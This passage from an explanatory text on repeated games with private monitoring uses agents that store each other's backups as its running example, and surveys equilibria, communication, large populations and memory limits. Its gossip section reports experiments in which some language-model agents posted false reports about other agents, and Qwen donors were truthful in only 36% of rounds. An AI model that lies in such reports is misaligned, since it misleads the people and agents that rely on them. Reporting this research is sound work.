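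This works only when δ lies between about 0.38 and 0.58. At δ = 0.9, the agents would have to start with permanent defection 88% of the time, and after a few passes an agent would no longer want to punish a failure. More patient agents can use Glenn Ellison's device of dividing the relationship into several separate games. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form the first, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form the second, and an agent's conduct in one game doesn't affect the others. The discount factor within each game is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the agents' average payoff is 1.75. If the agents can see a shared random draw, they can instead use it to restart the game at random, which also makes them behave as if they were less patient.

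Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extended the approach to all prisoner's dilemmas and to more than two players. Sekiguchi applied it to barter in a ring, where each trader receives goods from one neighbour and supplies the other. Suppose five agents store backups this way. If one deletes the copy it holds, the owner notices and stops storing for the next agent, and the punishment passes round the ring until it reaches the offender four rounds later. Even with almost perfect tests, cooperation requires δ⁴ to exceed 1/3, so δ must be above about 0.76.

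### When both agents see nearly the same thing

Agents can also punish without initial randomisation if their signals are closely related. Suppose the monitoring service still posts a shared alarm, but each agent misreads it once in a thousand rounds. An agent that sees an alarm can then be 98% sure that its partner saw one too, compared with 5% with the independent tests.

Mailath and Morris (2000), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, show that if strategies depend only on a limited number of recent signals, an equilibrium under public signals is also an equilibrium in every sufficiently similar game with private signals. Under such strategies, agents stop using a misread signal after a few rounds. Grim trigger has no limit on memory, so one misreading can leave the agents in different states permanently. For some payoffs and error rates, grim trigger fails no matter how rarely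 the agents misread the alarm. Mailath and Morris also derived a folk theorem from their result, but its strategies did not have the limited memory they claimed. Hörner and Olszewski later corrected the mistake.

A weaker relationship between the signals can be enough. Bhaskar and Obara give the exact condition for an equilibrium in which both agents are certain to start with grim trigger. With an error rate of 5%, both tests must be wrong in the same round more than 0.263% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the errors are independent. If both are wrong together 1% of the time, perhaps because the tests use the same unreliable connection, the equilibrium exists for δ between 0.380 and 0.425. At δ = 0.4, it gives each agent a payoff of 1.92. Errors that affect both agents at once can therefore be better for a designer than the same number of independent errors.

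### Making the partner indifferent

All these strategies require an agent to estimate what its partner has seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found strategies that don't require such estimates, as did Michele Piccione. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, named and defined the general class. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the others have privately observed, so a player would have no reason to change its strategy even if it read its partner's entire log.

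In the backup game, each agent can use a program with two states. The program stores the partner's copy in the cooperative state and deletes it in the punishing state. After a failed test, it switches from cooperative to punishing with probability s, and after a passed test, it switches back with probability s. Otherwise it stays in its current state.

Let V be an agent's average discounted payoff when its partner is in the cooperative state, and W its average discounted payoff when the partner is in the punishing state. If the partner is in the cooperative state, the agent's two actions give it the following payoffs.

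- Storing gives 2(1 − δ) + δ[V − 0.05s(V − W)].
- Deleting gives 3(1 − δ) + δ[V − 0.95s(V − W)].

These are equal if 1 − δ = 0.9δs(V − W), and both then equal V. Substituting gives V = 2 − 0.05/0.9, or about 1.944. If the partner is punishing, the payoffs are as follows.

- Storing gives −(1 − δ) + δ[W + 0.95s(V − W)].
- Deleting gives δ[W + 0.05s(V − W)].

The same condition makes these equal, and W is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. Since V − W is then 1.889, the switching probability must be

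s = (1 − δ)/(1.7δ),

or about 0.065 at δ = 0.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so δ must be at least 0.37.

Both agents start in the cooperative state and average 1.944, the most they could average with a shared alarm that punishes both. The figures match because here too each false alarm lowers an agent's payoff by just enough to deter deletion. The agents no longer have to start and stop a punishment together. A's payoff depends on B's state, which A can't see, but A doesn't need to see it because storing and deleting are equally good for A whichever state B is in.

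Generous tit-for-tat produces the same indifference when its probability of forgiving, f, is at the limit described earlier. With 5% errors, that limit falls to 1 − 1/(2.7δ), or 0.59 at δ = 0.9. Two agents using it also form a belief-free equilibrium, with the same average of 1.944 and the same requirement that δ be at least 0.37.

Generous tit-for-tat is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know when the relationship will end, because its payoff averages 1.93 a round in the long run. Two-state programs designed for δ = 0.9 average only 1, the same as plain tit-for-tat. They take about 320 rounds on average to fall into mutual defection, and just as long to get out. That defection hardly affects their discounted payoff, because at δ = 0.9 the agents expect to meet only ten times.

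The two-state program supports many more outcomes. It can hold its partner's payoff down to 0.056, whereas generous tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 can't reduce its partner's payoff below 1.64. Ely and Välimäki used strategies that programs with finitely many states can run, and proved that patient players with accurate enough signals can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax in the prisoner's dilemma.

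Ely and colleagues adapted the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti to work out which payoffs belief-free equilibria can support in any two-player game. If the players share a random draw, programs with two states are enough to support all of these payoffs. But in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria cannot support some outcomes, even as monitoring errors approach zero.

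### No strict reason to follow the program

An agent that is indifferent between storing and deleting has no reason to choose each with the prescribed probability. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) examines what happens if some members of a large population play a different strategy. Suppose that in the backup game most agents run the two-state program and a few are defectors, which always delete. Both types average 1.944 against the two-state program. Against a defector, the two-state program averages −0.65 at δ = 0.9, while another defector gets 0. Defectors therefore do better overall in any mixture of the two types, so they spread.

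Heller proves that this weakness is general. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only belief-free equilibria that repeat a stage-game equilibrium pass even a mild test of stability. Sugaya and Takahashi had found that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring. Heller suggests that, together, the two results leave permanent defection as the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is stable in both senses.

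Small random variations in payoffs cause a similar problem. An indifferent agent whose storage costs vary slightly from round to round would store when storage was cheap and delete when it was expensive, regardless of its test results. In *Anti-folk theorem in repeated games* (2012), Peski shows that players with small private payoff shocks can again only play stage-game equilibria if they remember only a limited past and their signals take infinitely many, closely connected values.

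The indifference also holds only for the right δ. With s = 0.065, a partner whose δ is 0.8 would do best by always deleting, while one whose δ is 0.95 would do best by always storing and never punishing. This is why, when the private signals are independent, only defection meets the standard of Cavounidis and colleagues, which requires strategies to remain optimal at every high δ.

These objections matter more when the programs can change. A program makes its random draws even when it gains nothing from them, so two builders who have fixed their code can rely on the equilibrium. If builders keep revising their code, or agents learn from their payoffs, nothing pushes them back to the prescribed probabilities after a small departure.

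Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate. In theory, they should have retaliated less. To keep a partner indifferent at δ = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat must lower its chance of cooperating after a failed test by 0.41 if tests err 5% of the time, and by 0.62 if they err 20% of the time.

### General folk theorems

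Hörner and Olszewski proved in 2006 that the folk theorem holds when private signals are almost perfect. Their proof covers any finite number of players and actions, assumes full dimensionality, and requires neither communication nor a shared random draw. Players divide time into long blocks. Before each block, a player privately decides whether to treat its partner well or badly, and the strategies make it indifferent between the two at that point. Within a block, players can coordinate on a much wider range of actions than a belief-free equilibrium allows.

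If signals are much less accurate, an agent can gather many of them in a review phase before it acts. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used this approach to prove a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of any accuracy. In the earlier review example, an agent that could see how it was doing had an incentive to delete its copy once it was likely to pass. Private tests remove that problem if their errors are independent, because B can't infer A's results from its own and so can't tell how its review is going.

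The problem returns when errors are correlated. If both tests fail more often when the network is slow, an agent that has seen many failures can infer that its partner has too. It may then stop trying if it expects to fail the review, or cut back once it expects to pass. Takuo Sugaya's 2022 folk theorem overcomes this problem. It covers games with any number of players and almost all private monitoring structures, as long as each player has enough possible signals. The payoffs must exceed the minmax that opponents can impose without randomising, and the players again need no way to communicate.

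These constructions let players communicate through their actions. After a review, A could store B's copy for 11 rounds to mean "you passed", or delete it for 11 rounds to mean "you failed". If B goes by the majority of its test results, it misreads the message about six times in a million. In a review of 10,000 rounds, the message takes up about a thousandth of the time. The strategies must also make A willing to send the right message and specify what the players do if they misunderstand each other, which is why the proofs are so long. The theorems guarantee that such strategies exist for patient enough players, but agents in a relationship of ordinary length may never finish a block.

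### Larger observation errors

Without long reviews, belief-free cooperation needs fairly accurate tests. The next table shows what generous tit-for-tat can achieve in the backup game when each agent keeps the other indifferent.

| Test error rate | Average payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.990 | 0.340 |
| 5% | 1.944 | 0.370 |
| 10% | 1.875 | 0.417 |
| 20% | 1.667 | 0.556 |
| 30% | 1.250 | 0.833 |

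At an error rate of one third or more, it can't sustain cooperation at any δ. The two-state program has the same limits.

*Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* (Shigenaka, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2017) widens this range by giving each player a third action. It gives the player the same payoff as cooperating but lowers the other's payoff by α. In the backup game, an agent could keep its partner's copy but respond slowly to requests for it. No agent would choose this in a single meeting, since deleting the copy gives a higher payoff, but it is a convenient punishment because the punisher loses nothing by using it instead of cooperating normally.

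An agent that sees a sign of deletion responds slowly in the next round, then returns to normal unless it sees another sign. The test now has three possible results, one for each action, and gives each wrong result with probability ε. Deletion raises the chance of punishment from ε to 1 − 2ε. In an earlier short paper with the same title, Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016) prove that this strategy is a belief-free equilibrium exactly when α is at least x/(δ(1 − 3ε)), where x is the gain from deviating, which is 1 here.

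With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the partner must lose at least 1.31 from slow service, and the agents average 1.94. With ε = 0.25, the test is right only half the time and the two-state program fails at every δ. The third action still lets the agents average 1 each, provided the partner can lose 4.44 from slow service, more than the 3 it would lose from deletion. For two players, Shigenaka and colleagues prove that when α is set at its best level, no belief-free equilibrium does better. But the designer has to be able to choose α, and many systems have no punishment that is harsh, adjustable and harmless to the agent that imposes it.

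### Telling each other what the tests showed

Agents that can exchange messages could report their test results after each round. Truthful reports would give them a shared record with a separate result for each copy, so they could use the payments described earlier. But A will report a failure every round if B has to pay it 1.11 for each one, and will never report a failure if doing so leads both agents to defect.

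In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who publicly report their private signals. According to Heller, their equilibria make each player indifferent between reporting truthfully and lying, whatever the others report. A player's payoff therefore can't depend on its own report. With three agents, B can pay the 1.11 to C when A reports a failure. A then gains nothing from lying, and since the money stays within the group, agents that take turns in these roles still average 2. The scheme fails if A and C secretly share the payments.

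With only two agents, there is no third agent to receive B's payment. If B must give the money to an outsider, each agent loses 0.056 a round on average and again gets 1.944. Reporting less often reduces this loss, for the same reason that delaying the shared log did. If A reports every two rounds and B pays only when both tests failed, the average rises to about 1.972. The delay works here because only A has the test results until it reports.

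A designer might prefer to give agents a positive reason to be honest, for example by having two of them test the same copy and rewarding them if their reports agree. This can work only if the two tests tend to fail together. If their errors are independent, the scheme has the same problem as grim trigger. An agent whose test fails still knows that the copy's holder cooperated, so it expects the other test to have passed and does best to report a pass too.

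Communication makes cooperation more stable as well as more profitable. In the equilibria with reports, players strictly prefer the prescribed actions and are indifferent only about what they say. Heller argues that these equilibria therefore pass a stability test that belief-free equilibria fail. He leaves open whether any strategy without communication can produce stable cooperation when private signals are independent. This matters for competition law because, if no such strategy exists, firms with such signals would have to talk to each other to collude.

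Reports must also contain enough information to identify the offender. Laclau's *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2012) studies players on a network who see their own payoffs but not their neighbours' actions, and who can communicate freely. In this setting, the folk theorem holds exactly when no two players have the same set of neighbours. For instance, if two storage agents serve exactly the same clients, each can blame the other for a client's losses.

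### Logs that nobody can forge

Software agents can sometimes replace a report with proof. A digital signature shows who wrote a log entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true. If A runs the test and signs the result, A can sign a false report of failure as easily as a true one. The signature has to come from someone who gains nothing by lying, or the entry has to contain evidence that others can check. For example, B could answer each test with a signed value that it can compute only if it still has the data. A third agent could then verify B's answer without trusting A.

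Even with such evidence, A can leave out entries. If A profits from failures, it can hide B's correct answer and claim that B never sent one. Numbering the tests in advance reveals that an answer is missing, but not whether A hid it or B failed to reply. To settle this, B can post each answer by a deadline directly to a log that both agents can read. A missing answer then counts against B, even if the network was at fault.

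If such a log is complete and both agents see the same version, their monitoring is public again. The remaining errors, such as late answers, become false alarms on a shared record. The agents can then use the payments or the running balance described earlier, and neither has to guess what the other has seen or randomize between storing and deleting.

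## Cooperation in large populations of agents

Software agents often deal with a different partner each time. An agent that deletes one partner's copy may never meet that partner again, so other agents have to punish it, and they need some way to find out what it did.

### How one defection spreads

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that agents can sustain cooperation without a shared record, even if they can't recognise each other. Suppose a scheduler randomly pairs 1,000 anonymous agents each round to play the backup game. Under a contagion strategy, each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone from then on. After one defection, the number of defectors at first roughly doubles each round, reaching about 640 after ten rounds and practically all the agents after thirteen. The first defector can exploit cooperative partners for only about ten rounds,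 so the threat of contagion deters it if δ is at least about 0.89, compared with 1/3 for a fixed pair with perfect detection.

Agents must also be willing to spread the punishment by defecting after they meet a defector. Early in an outbreak of defection, an agent can delay the collapse of cooperation by continuing to cooperate, which lowers its payoff by 1 a round. With these payoffs, the delay is worthwhile once δ exceeds about 0.97, and the threat is then no longer credible. Kandori avoided the problem by assuming that an agent who cooperates with a defector receives a very low payoff. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that this assumption is unnecessary, because very patient agents can divide their play into separate games, as described earlier, and so behave as if they were less patient.

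A false alarm sets off the same collapse as a real defection, and a large population produces false alarms more often. If each agent misreads one test in 100,000, the first false alarm comes after 50,000 rounds on average with two agents, but after only 100 with a thousand, and cooperation among the thousand ends about thirteen rounds later. Ellison's remedy is for all agents to start afresh occasionally, at times set by a shared random draw. At δ = 0.99, a restart with probability 0.08 in each round still deters defection and keeps the average payoff at about 1.9. But if tests err 5% of the time, about 50 of the thousand agents start defecting after the first round. One more defector then makes almost no difference, so no restart rule can deter defection.

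One permanently faulty agent is just as damaging. If a full disk prevents it from ever storing a copy, every restart leads to a new outbreak of defection. If a healthy agent also defects, the next collapse comes only about one round sooner, so healthy agents do better by defecting immediately.

In this setting the agents together have plenty of information, because each sees its partner's move, but that information is scattered across the population. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which every agent sees the same record but it may contain too little information about each of them.

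### How much a shared record can carry

Without faults, a single alarm that sounds whenever at least one copy is missing can support cooperation in a group of any size, because each agent knows that deleting its copy would set off the alarm. But if each of 1,000 agents accidentally loses its copy once in 1,000 rounds on average, the alarm sounds in 63% of rounds even when nobody deletes anything. By the earlier formula for punishing everyone after a shared alarm, the average payoff then can't exceed 0.28. If accidents are twice as common, this kind of punishment can't sustain cooperation at all.

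Sugaya and Wolitzky use channel capacity, a concept from information theory, to measure how much a record can reveal. Before reading the record, an observer is uncertain which copies survived the round. Reading it removes some of that uncertainty, and the average amount removed is called mutual information. Channel capacity, C, is the highest possible value of this average, whatever the agents' behaviour. A record with only two possible entries has a capacity of at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A record with a separate, accurate result for each of 1,000 copies can carry up to 1,000 bits.

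Their first theorem concerns the amount an agent could gain in the current round by deviating, averaged over all N agents and over the course of play. In any Nash equilibrium, this average is at most

κū √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ).

Here ū is the range of an agent's payoffs, C is measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), and κ = √2(1 − 2π)/π. The number π is the minimum level of noise. Every possible outcome for an agent has probability at least π, whatever the agent does. If capacity per agent, C/N, is much smaller than the discount rate 1 − δ, the bound is close to zero. Agents then have almost nothing to gain by deviating, so they play much as they would in a single meeting, and cooperation is impossible.

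The proof combines the same authors' earlier bound on incentives with the fact that, when faults are independent, the record's information about one agent doesn't overlap with its information about another. The amounts of information about each agent therefore add up to at most C, and the average per agent is at most C/N.

If the record carries one bit per round and there are 1,000 agents, its capacity is about 0.0007 nats per agent. Suppose every agent would gain 1 by deleting and payoffs range from −1 to 3. When π is 0.3, the theorem rules out cooperation below δ = 0.96. When π is 0.05, κ is so large that the theorem rules it out only below δ = 0.12. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the bound scales than for finding exact thresholds. If the capacity of the record stays the same, doubling the number of agents doubles the minimum value of δ/(1 − δ), which is roughly the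 expected length of the relationship.

Random audits let agents cooperate using one public bit per round. After each round, the monitoring service picks one of the 1,000 agents at random and publishes its test result, with the usual p = 0.05 and q = 0.95. An agent that fails pays the others a fine. Because each agent is audited on average once in 1,000 rounds, the fine must be 1,111 to deter deletion. Agents will pay it to avoid permanent defection if δ is at least 0.998, which means they must expect to interact for about 560 rounds. Their average payoff is then 2, because the fines stay within the group. Two agents need a fine of only 2.22 and must expect to interact for just over two rounds.

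Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near converse of their first theorem. It assumes that the record contains a separate, independent signal about each agent, and that these signals satisfy η-individual identifiability. Under this condition, every deviation must have a detectability (the measure used in their earlier bound) of at least η, counting only signals that have a probability of at least η when the agent does as agreed. The evidence therefore can't consist only of very rare signals.

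If (1 − δ) × log N is small enough compared with η, the agents can sustain any payoffs well inside the set of payoffs that give every agent at least as much as some mixture of stage-game equilibria. Random audits meet the condition, and their capacity is roughly proportional to the number of agents audited. The two theorems therefore differ by a factor of about log N, which is 6.9 for 1,000 agents and 13.8 for a million.

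The first theorem limits only the average temptation, so it is less restrictive when few agents are tempted. In one of the paper's examples, a single seller chooses between high and low quality and everyone else decides whether to buy. Only the seller gains by cheating, so one bit about the seller is enough for any number of buyers. Capacity also grows with the population when a platform publishes a rating for every seller, as eBay does.

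### Why punishing everyone fails in large groups

A detailed record helps little if agents respond by punishing the whole group. Suppose the service publishes a separate result for each of the 1,000 copies every round, but the agents can only all cooperate or all defect, as in a price war. Their best rule is to defect when the number of failed tests exceeds a limit. About 50 tests fail by chance in an ordinary round, give or take 7, and a deletion adds at most one. With a limit near 50, the agents would punish about half the time, and one deletion would hardly change the chance of punishment.

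They do better with a limit of 77 failures, which honest agents reach about once in 6,300 rounds. But a single deletion is then so unlikely to decide whether the limit is reached that the punishment must lower each agent's payoff by about 11,600. The next table gives the shortest expected relationship in which some limit can deter deletion, and the average payoff at that length.

| Number of agents | Limit on failed tests | Expected rounds needed | Average payoff |
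|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 18 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 77 | nearly 80,000 | 0.15 |

With the same record and individual fines of 1.11, agents earn an average payoff of 2 in a group of any size, and the relationship has to last only 1.6 rounds on average.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this difference is general. When all the agents' future payoffs must rise and fall together, or in fixed proportion, cooperation requires a relationship whose length grows almost exponentially with the number of agents. More information doesn't help, because the group only needs to learn from the record whether to punish, and cooperation is limited by the agents' patience.

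A Canadian cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers is an example of individual punishment on a large scale. It monitors each member's sales, and members who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Fear of a price war doesn't appear to keep members in line.

### Language models that advise many clients

Agents that appear separate may be taking instructions from the same language model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the models as the players. Each model advises a known share of a very large population and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Clients meet at random and follow their model's advice.

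Shared advice can produce cooperation even without repetition. In the backup game, if a model advises more than a third of the agents, its clients do better on average when it tells them all to store, because the benefit of 3 goes to another client often enough to outweigh the cost of 1. They can still do worse than the clients of a smaller model. If one model advises 90% of agents and another 10%, the first tells its clients to store and they average 1.7, while the second tells its clients to delete and they average 2.7. Shaki and colleagues find the same pattern in their own prisoner's dilemma. They also show that shared advice has no effect in a single meeting if each model advises only one side, such as buyers.

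If the game were played only once, four models that each advise a quarter of the agents would all recommend deletion, so they need repeated play to cooperate. After each round, a model has a record of every move in its clients' games, but not of which model advised the other side. Because the population is treated as infinitely large, these moves reveal the exact share of all agents that deleted a copy. If that share is 1% when it should be zero, one of the models must have deviated, but it could be any of the four.

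The proof solves this problem by inspecting one model at a time.

1. During a block of T rounds, the other models follow the agreed plan exactly. The inspected model also follows it, except that in each round, with a small probability p, it makes a test move by giving all its clients in each role the same randomly chosen instruction.
2. If the share of agents taking some action in any round was larger than the inspected model could have caused alone, another model must have deviated. The inspected model is then in the clear, and the inspection passes to the next one.
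3. If this didn't happen but play departed from the plan in more than 3p of the rounds, the other models hold the inspected model down to its minmax payoff for K rounds. They then inspect it again.
4. Otherwise the same model goes through another block.

In the backup game, a test can make the inspected model's entire quarter of the population delete. If another model secretly instructs 1% of agents to delete in the same round, the total is 26%, which the inspected model couldn't have caused alone. The timing of tests is hidden from deviators, so a model that deviates often will soon do so during a test, and the inspection will move to another model. When the deviator itself is inspected, it can't clear itself, because it can't make more than its own share of the population delete.

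The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating for a whole block. Here a model's clients could average at most 2.25 instead of 2 by deleting while everyone else stores, so K must be about an eighth of T.

Shaki and colleagues prove that, for any positive ε, sufficiently patient models can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above their minmax in an ε-equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no model can raise its average payoff by more than ε by changing its own strategy. The proof needs this margin because an inspected model can skip its costly tests, or deviate in a few rounds of each block, without triggering punishment. The theorem also doesn't establish subgame perfection, so the other models might gain by not carrying out the punishment.

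The blocks can be long. If tests occur in 1% of rounds, the bound in the proof requires blocks of about 50,000 rounds to keep the chance of a false punishment below one in 20,000. A larger difficulty is that the construction counts any difference from the planned shares as a departure. In an infinite population, random faults average out exactly. But if 10,000 clients each fail to store 5% of the time, the number of failures in a round typically differs from its average by about 22, so a model that told 20 clients to delete would be hard to notice.

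### Gossip among language-model agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study agents that never meet the same partner twice but can all read public messages. In each round, one agent, the donor, can give up c units of payoff so that another, the recipient, gains b units. The recipient then posts a message about what the donor did. Each agent alternates between the two roles each time it plays.

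An agent that always donates, and receives donations in return, has a total discounted payoff of −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …, which equals (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), where γ is the paper's discount factor. If refusing would lose it all future donations, the agent does at least as well by donating when this total is at least zero, which is equivalent to γ ≥ c/b.

This condition assumes that recipients report truthfully. As in the earlier folk theorems with communication, recipients are indifferent between telling the truth and lying. Occasional errors hardly change the threshold. With c = 1 and b = 5, it rises only from 0.2 to 0.22 if 5% of reports are wrong. But an honest agent would then lose its reputation after 20 donations on average and, under the paper's rule, could never regain it. If recipients post the same report whatever the donor does, no value of γ can sustain cooperation.

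The proof also has a gap that truthful reporting makes worse. Donors are supposed to refuse any recipient that someone has reported for defecting. But if the recipient truthfully reports the refusal, the donor gets a bad record too. When γ exceeds c/b, a donor with a good record would rather donate to a known defector than lose its own reputation, so the threat isn't credible. As written, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium but not the subgame-perfect equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues claim. The agents could fix this problem by excusing refusals to defectors, much as contrite tit-for-tat excuses provoked retaliation.

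In the experiments, nine agents play 36 rounds with c = 1 and b = 5, so every pair meets once and each agent makes four decisions as a donor. The prompts describe the agents as self-interested and rational, describe the game as endless, and state the value of γ. Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models released in 2024 and 2025, with five runs for each condition. The next table gives the percentage of donors that cooperated. The last column covers runs in which donors could also post reports about themselves.

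| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip and self-reports, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 | 73 |
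| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 | 1 | 94 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 71 |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model at γ = 0.99. DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini also followed the theory closely, cooperating very little at γ = 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, and often at 0.5. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated when there was gossip, even at γ = 0.1. It also cooperated 96% of the time when the prompt said that the game would end after 36 rounds, although defection is then the only equilibrium. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it was responding to the threat of a bad reputation. The averages for Gemini and Qwen in the main gossip condition are imprecise, with standard errors of 22 and 24 percentage points.

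Agents could lie, and some did. One Gemini agent praised a donor that had refused to give, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor that had given. Cooperation persisted despite these false messages in the main experiments, but having donors report their own actions harmed it more. Qwen's donors stopped cooperating entirely and reported truthfully in only 36% of rounds, while Llama's cooperation fell from 94% to 15%. DeepSeek's thinking mode still cooperated and told the truth every time.

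Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gave less to agents that kept defecting.

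## Memory, computation and readable code

The agents in the gossip experiments could consult every earlier message before choosing. Many programs store much less history and have little time to work out a strategy. But programs can sometimes show each other the exact rules they follow, which people can't do.

### How much memory a threat needs

Game theorists often model a program with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and what the agent just saw. Grim trigger needs two states, one for storing the partner's copy and one for deleting it forever. A three-round punishment needs four, because the agent has to count the rounds.

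| Rule in the backup game | States |
|---|---|
| Always delete | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 2 |
| Three-round punishment | 4 |
| Running balance with a debt limit of 3 | 9 |
| 100-round review in which the agent counts the alarms | about 2,650, plus the punishment |

The review needs so many states because the agent must track both the current round and the number of alarms so far. Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 states, so even this takes a program almost no memory. If the monitoring service counts the alarms and publishes only the total, the agent needs just 100 states to keep track of the rounds.

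An agent with a single state can't respond to anything its partner does, so it can't deter deviations at any discount factor. A language model is in this position if its operator clears its context after every round and passes on no notes. Pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning often have a memory of one round, which is enough to make punishment possible.

If each state costs a little to maintain, grim trigger's punishing state is never used under perfect detection, so an agent could save money by removing it. Its partner could then delete copies without being punished. If false alarms are frequent enough, the agent does better to keep the punishing state, because without it the agent would go on storing copies for a partner that had started to punish.

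Limited memory can also make cooperation possible. Players defect in every round if they know which round is the last, but an automaton with 1,000 states can't count to a million. Joseph Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* describes Abraham Neyman's 1985 result for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round. Roughly, if the game lasts n rounds and both automata have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k points per round. For a million rounds and k = 2, that average is more than 2.5 for automata with between a thousand and a trillion states.

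### Agents that see only recent results

Grim trigger's single bit of memory may record an alarm from a thousand rounds ago. A program that reads only the last K entries of the service's log before each choice no longer has access to the alarm after K rounds. A language model that is given only its most recent messages has the same limitation, unless it keeps a summary of the earlier ones.

*Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring* (Cole and Kocherlakota, 2001) studies symmetric equilibria in which strategies depend only on the last K public signals. In some settings, a large enough K allows the same payoffs as unlimited memory. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, however, permanent defection is the only such equilibrium for any finite K, even though unlimited memory allows higher payoffs.

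The backup game shows how this can happen. Suppose the alarm sounds 10% of the time if both agents store, 20% if one deletes and 90% if both delete. At δ = 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium and gives each agent a payoff of 0.69. Now suppose the agents see only the last K results, and consider two records that differ only in the oldest result. That result drops out of view after the current round, so it can't affect what the agents do later, and an alarm in the current round lowers their later payoffs by the same amount after either record. Could they store after one record and delete after the other?

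- An agent whose partner stores will also store only if an alarm costs at least 10, because deleting gains 1 and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.1.
- An agent whose partner deletes will also delete only if an alarm costs at most 1.43, because storing loses 1 and lowers the chance of an alarm by 0.7.

No cost meets both conditions, so the oldest result can't affect what the agents do. The same reasoning then applies to the next oldest, and so on, until the agents ignore the log and always delete. The usual alarm avoids this problem because it sounds almost as often when one copy is missing as when both are. An agent that remembers its own last move can avoid it too. If it deleted in the last round, it deletes again, so it can run grim trigger with a memory of one round.

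Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, attribute Cole and Kocherlakota's negative result to a further restriction in that analysis, not to finite memory. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, had already proved that when signals have full rank, two players using strategies with bounded memory can achieve every perfect public equilibrium payoff above that of some stage-game equilibrium. With more players, such strategies can achieve every perfect public equilibrium payoff above the minmax. The alarm in the example lacks full rank because it doesn't show who deviated.

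Mailath and Olszewski (2011), in *Folk theorems with bounded recall under (almost) perfect monitoring*, prove that bounded memory is enough for the ordinary folk theorem when players see every action. Their strategies remain an equilibrium if each player instead has its own slightly unreliable record, provided the records are highly correlated.

### Computing an equilibrium

A folk theorem guarantees that equilibria exist, but a developer still has to find one. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoff. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

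In the basic method Andersen and Conitzer explain, the computer first works out each player's minmax payoff using standard linear programming. It then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs, which the threat of punishment can sustain. For one-off games, however, nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in general.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) show in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that this advantage of repeated games disappears with three or more players. Even computing the minmax payoff becomes hard. In the game they construct, two players try to keep a third player's payoff low. Each of the two names a node in a network and one of three colours for it. The third player picks one of the two and guesses which node that player named. The third player scores 1 if the guess is right, if the other two gave the same node different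 colours, or if they gave linked nodes the same colour.

If a valid colouring of the n nodes exists, the two punishers can follow it and hold the third player to 1/n. If none exists, they sometimes contradict each other, and the third player can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minmax payoff accurately would therefore reveal whether the network has a valid colouring, a problem with no known efficient solution. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that this result kept Littman and Stone's technique from extending to more players.

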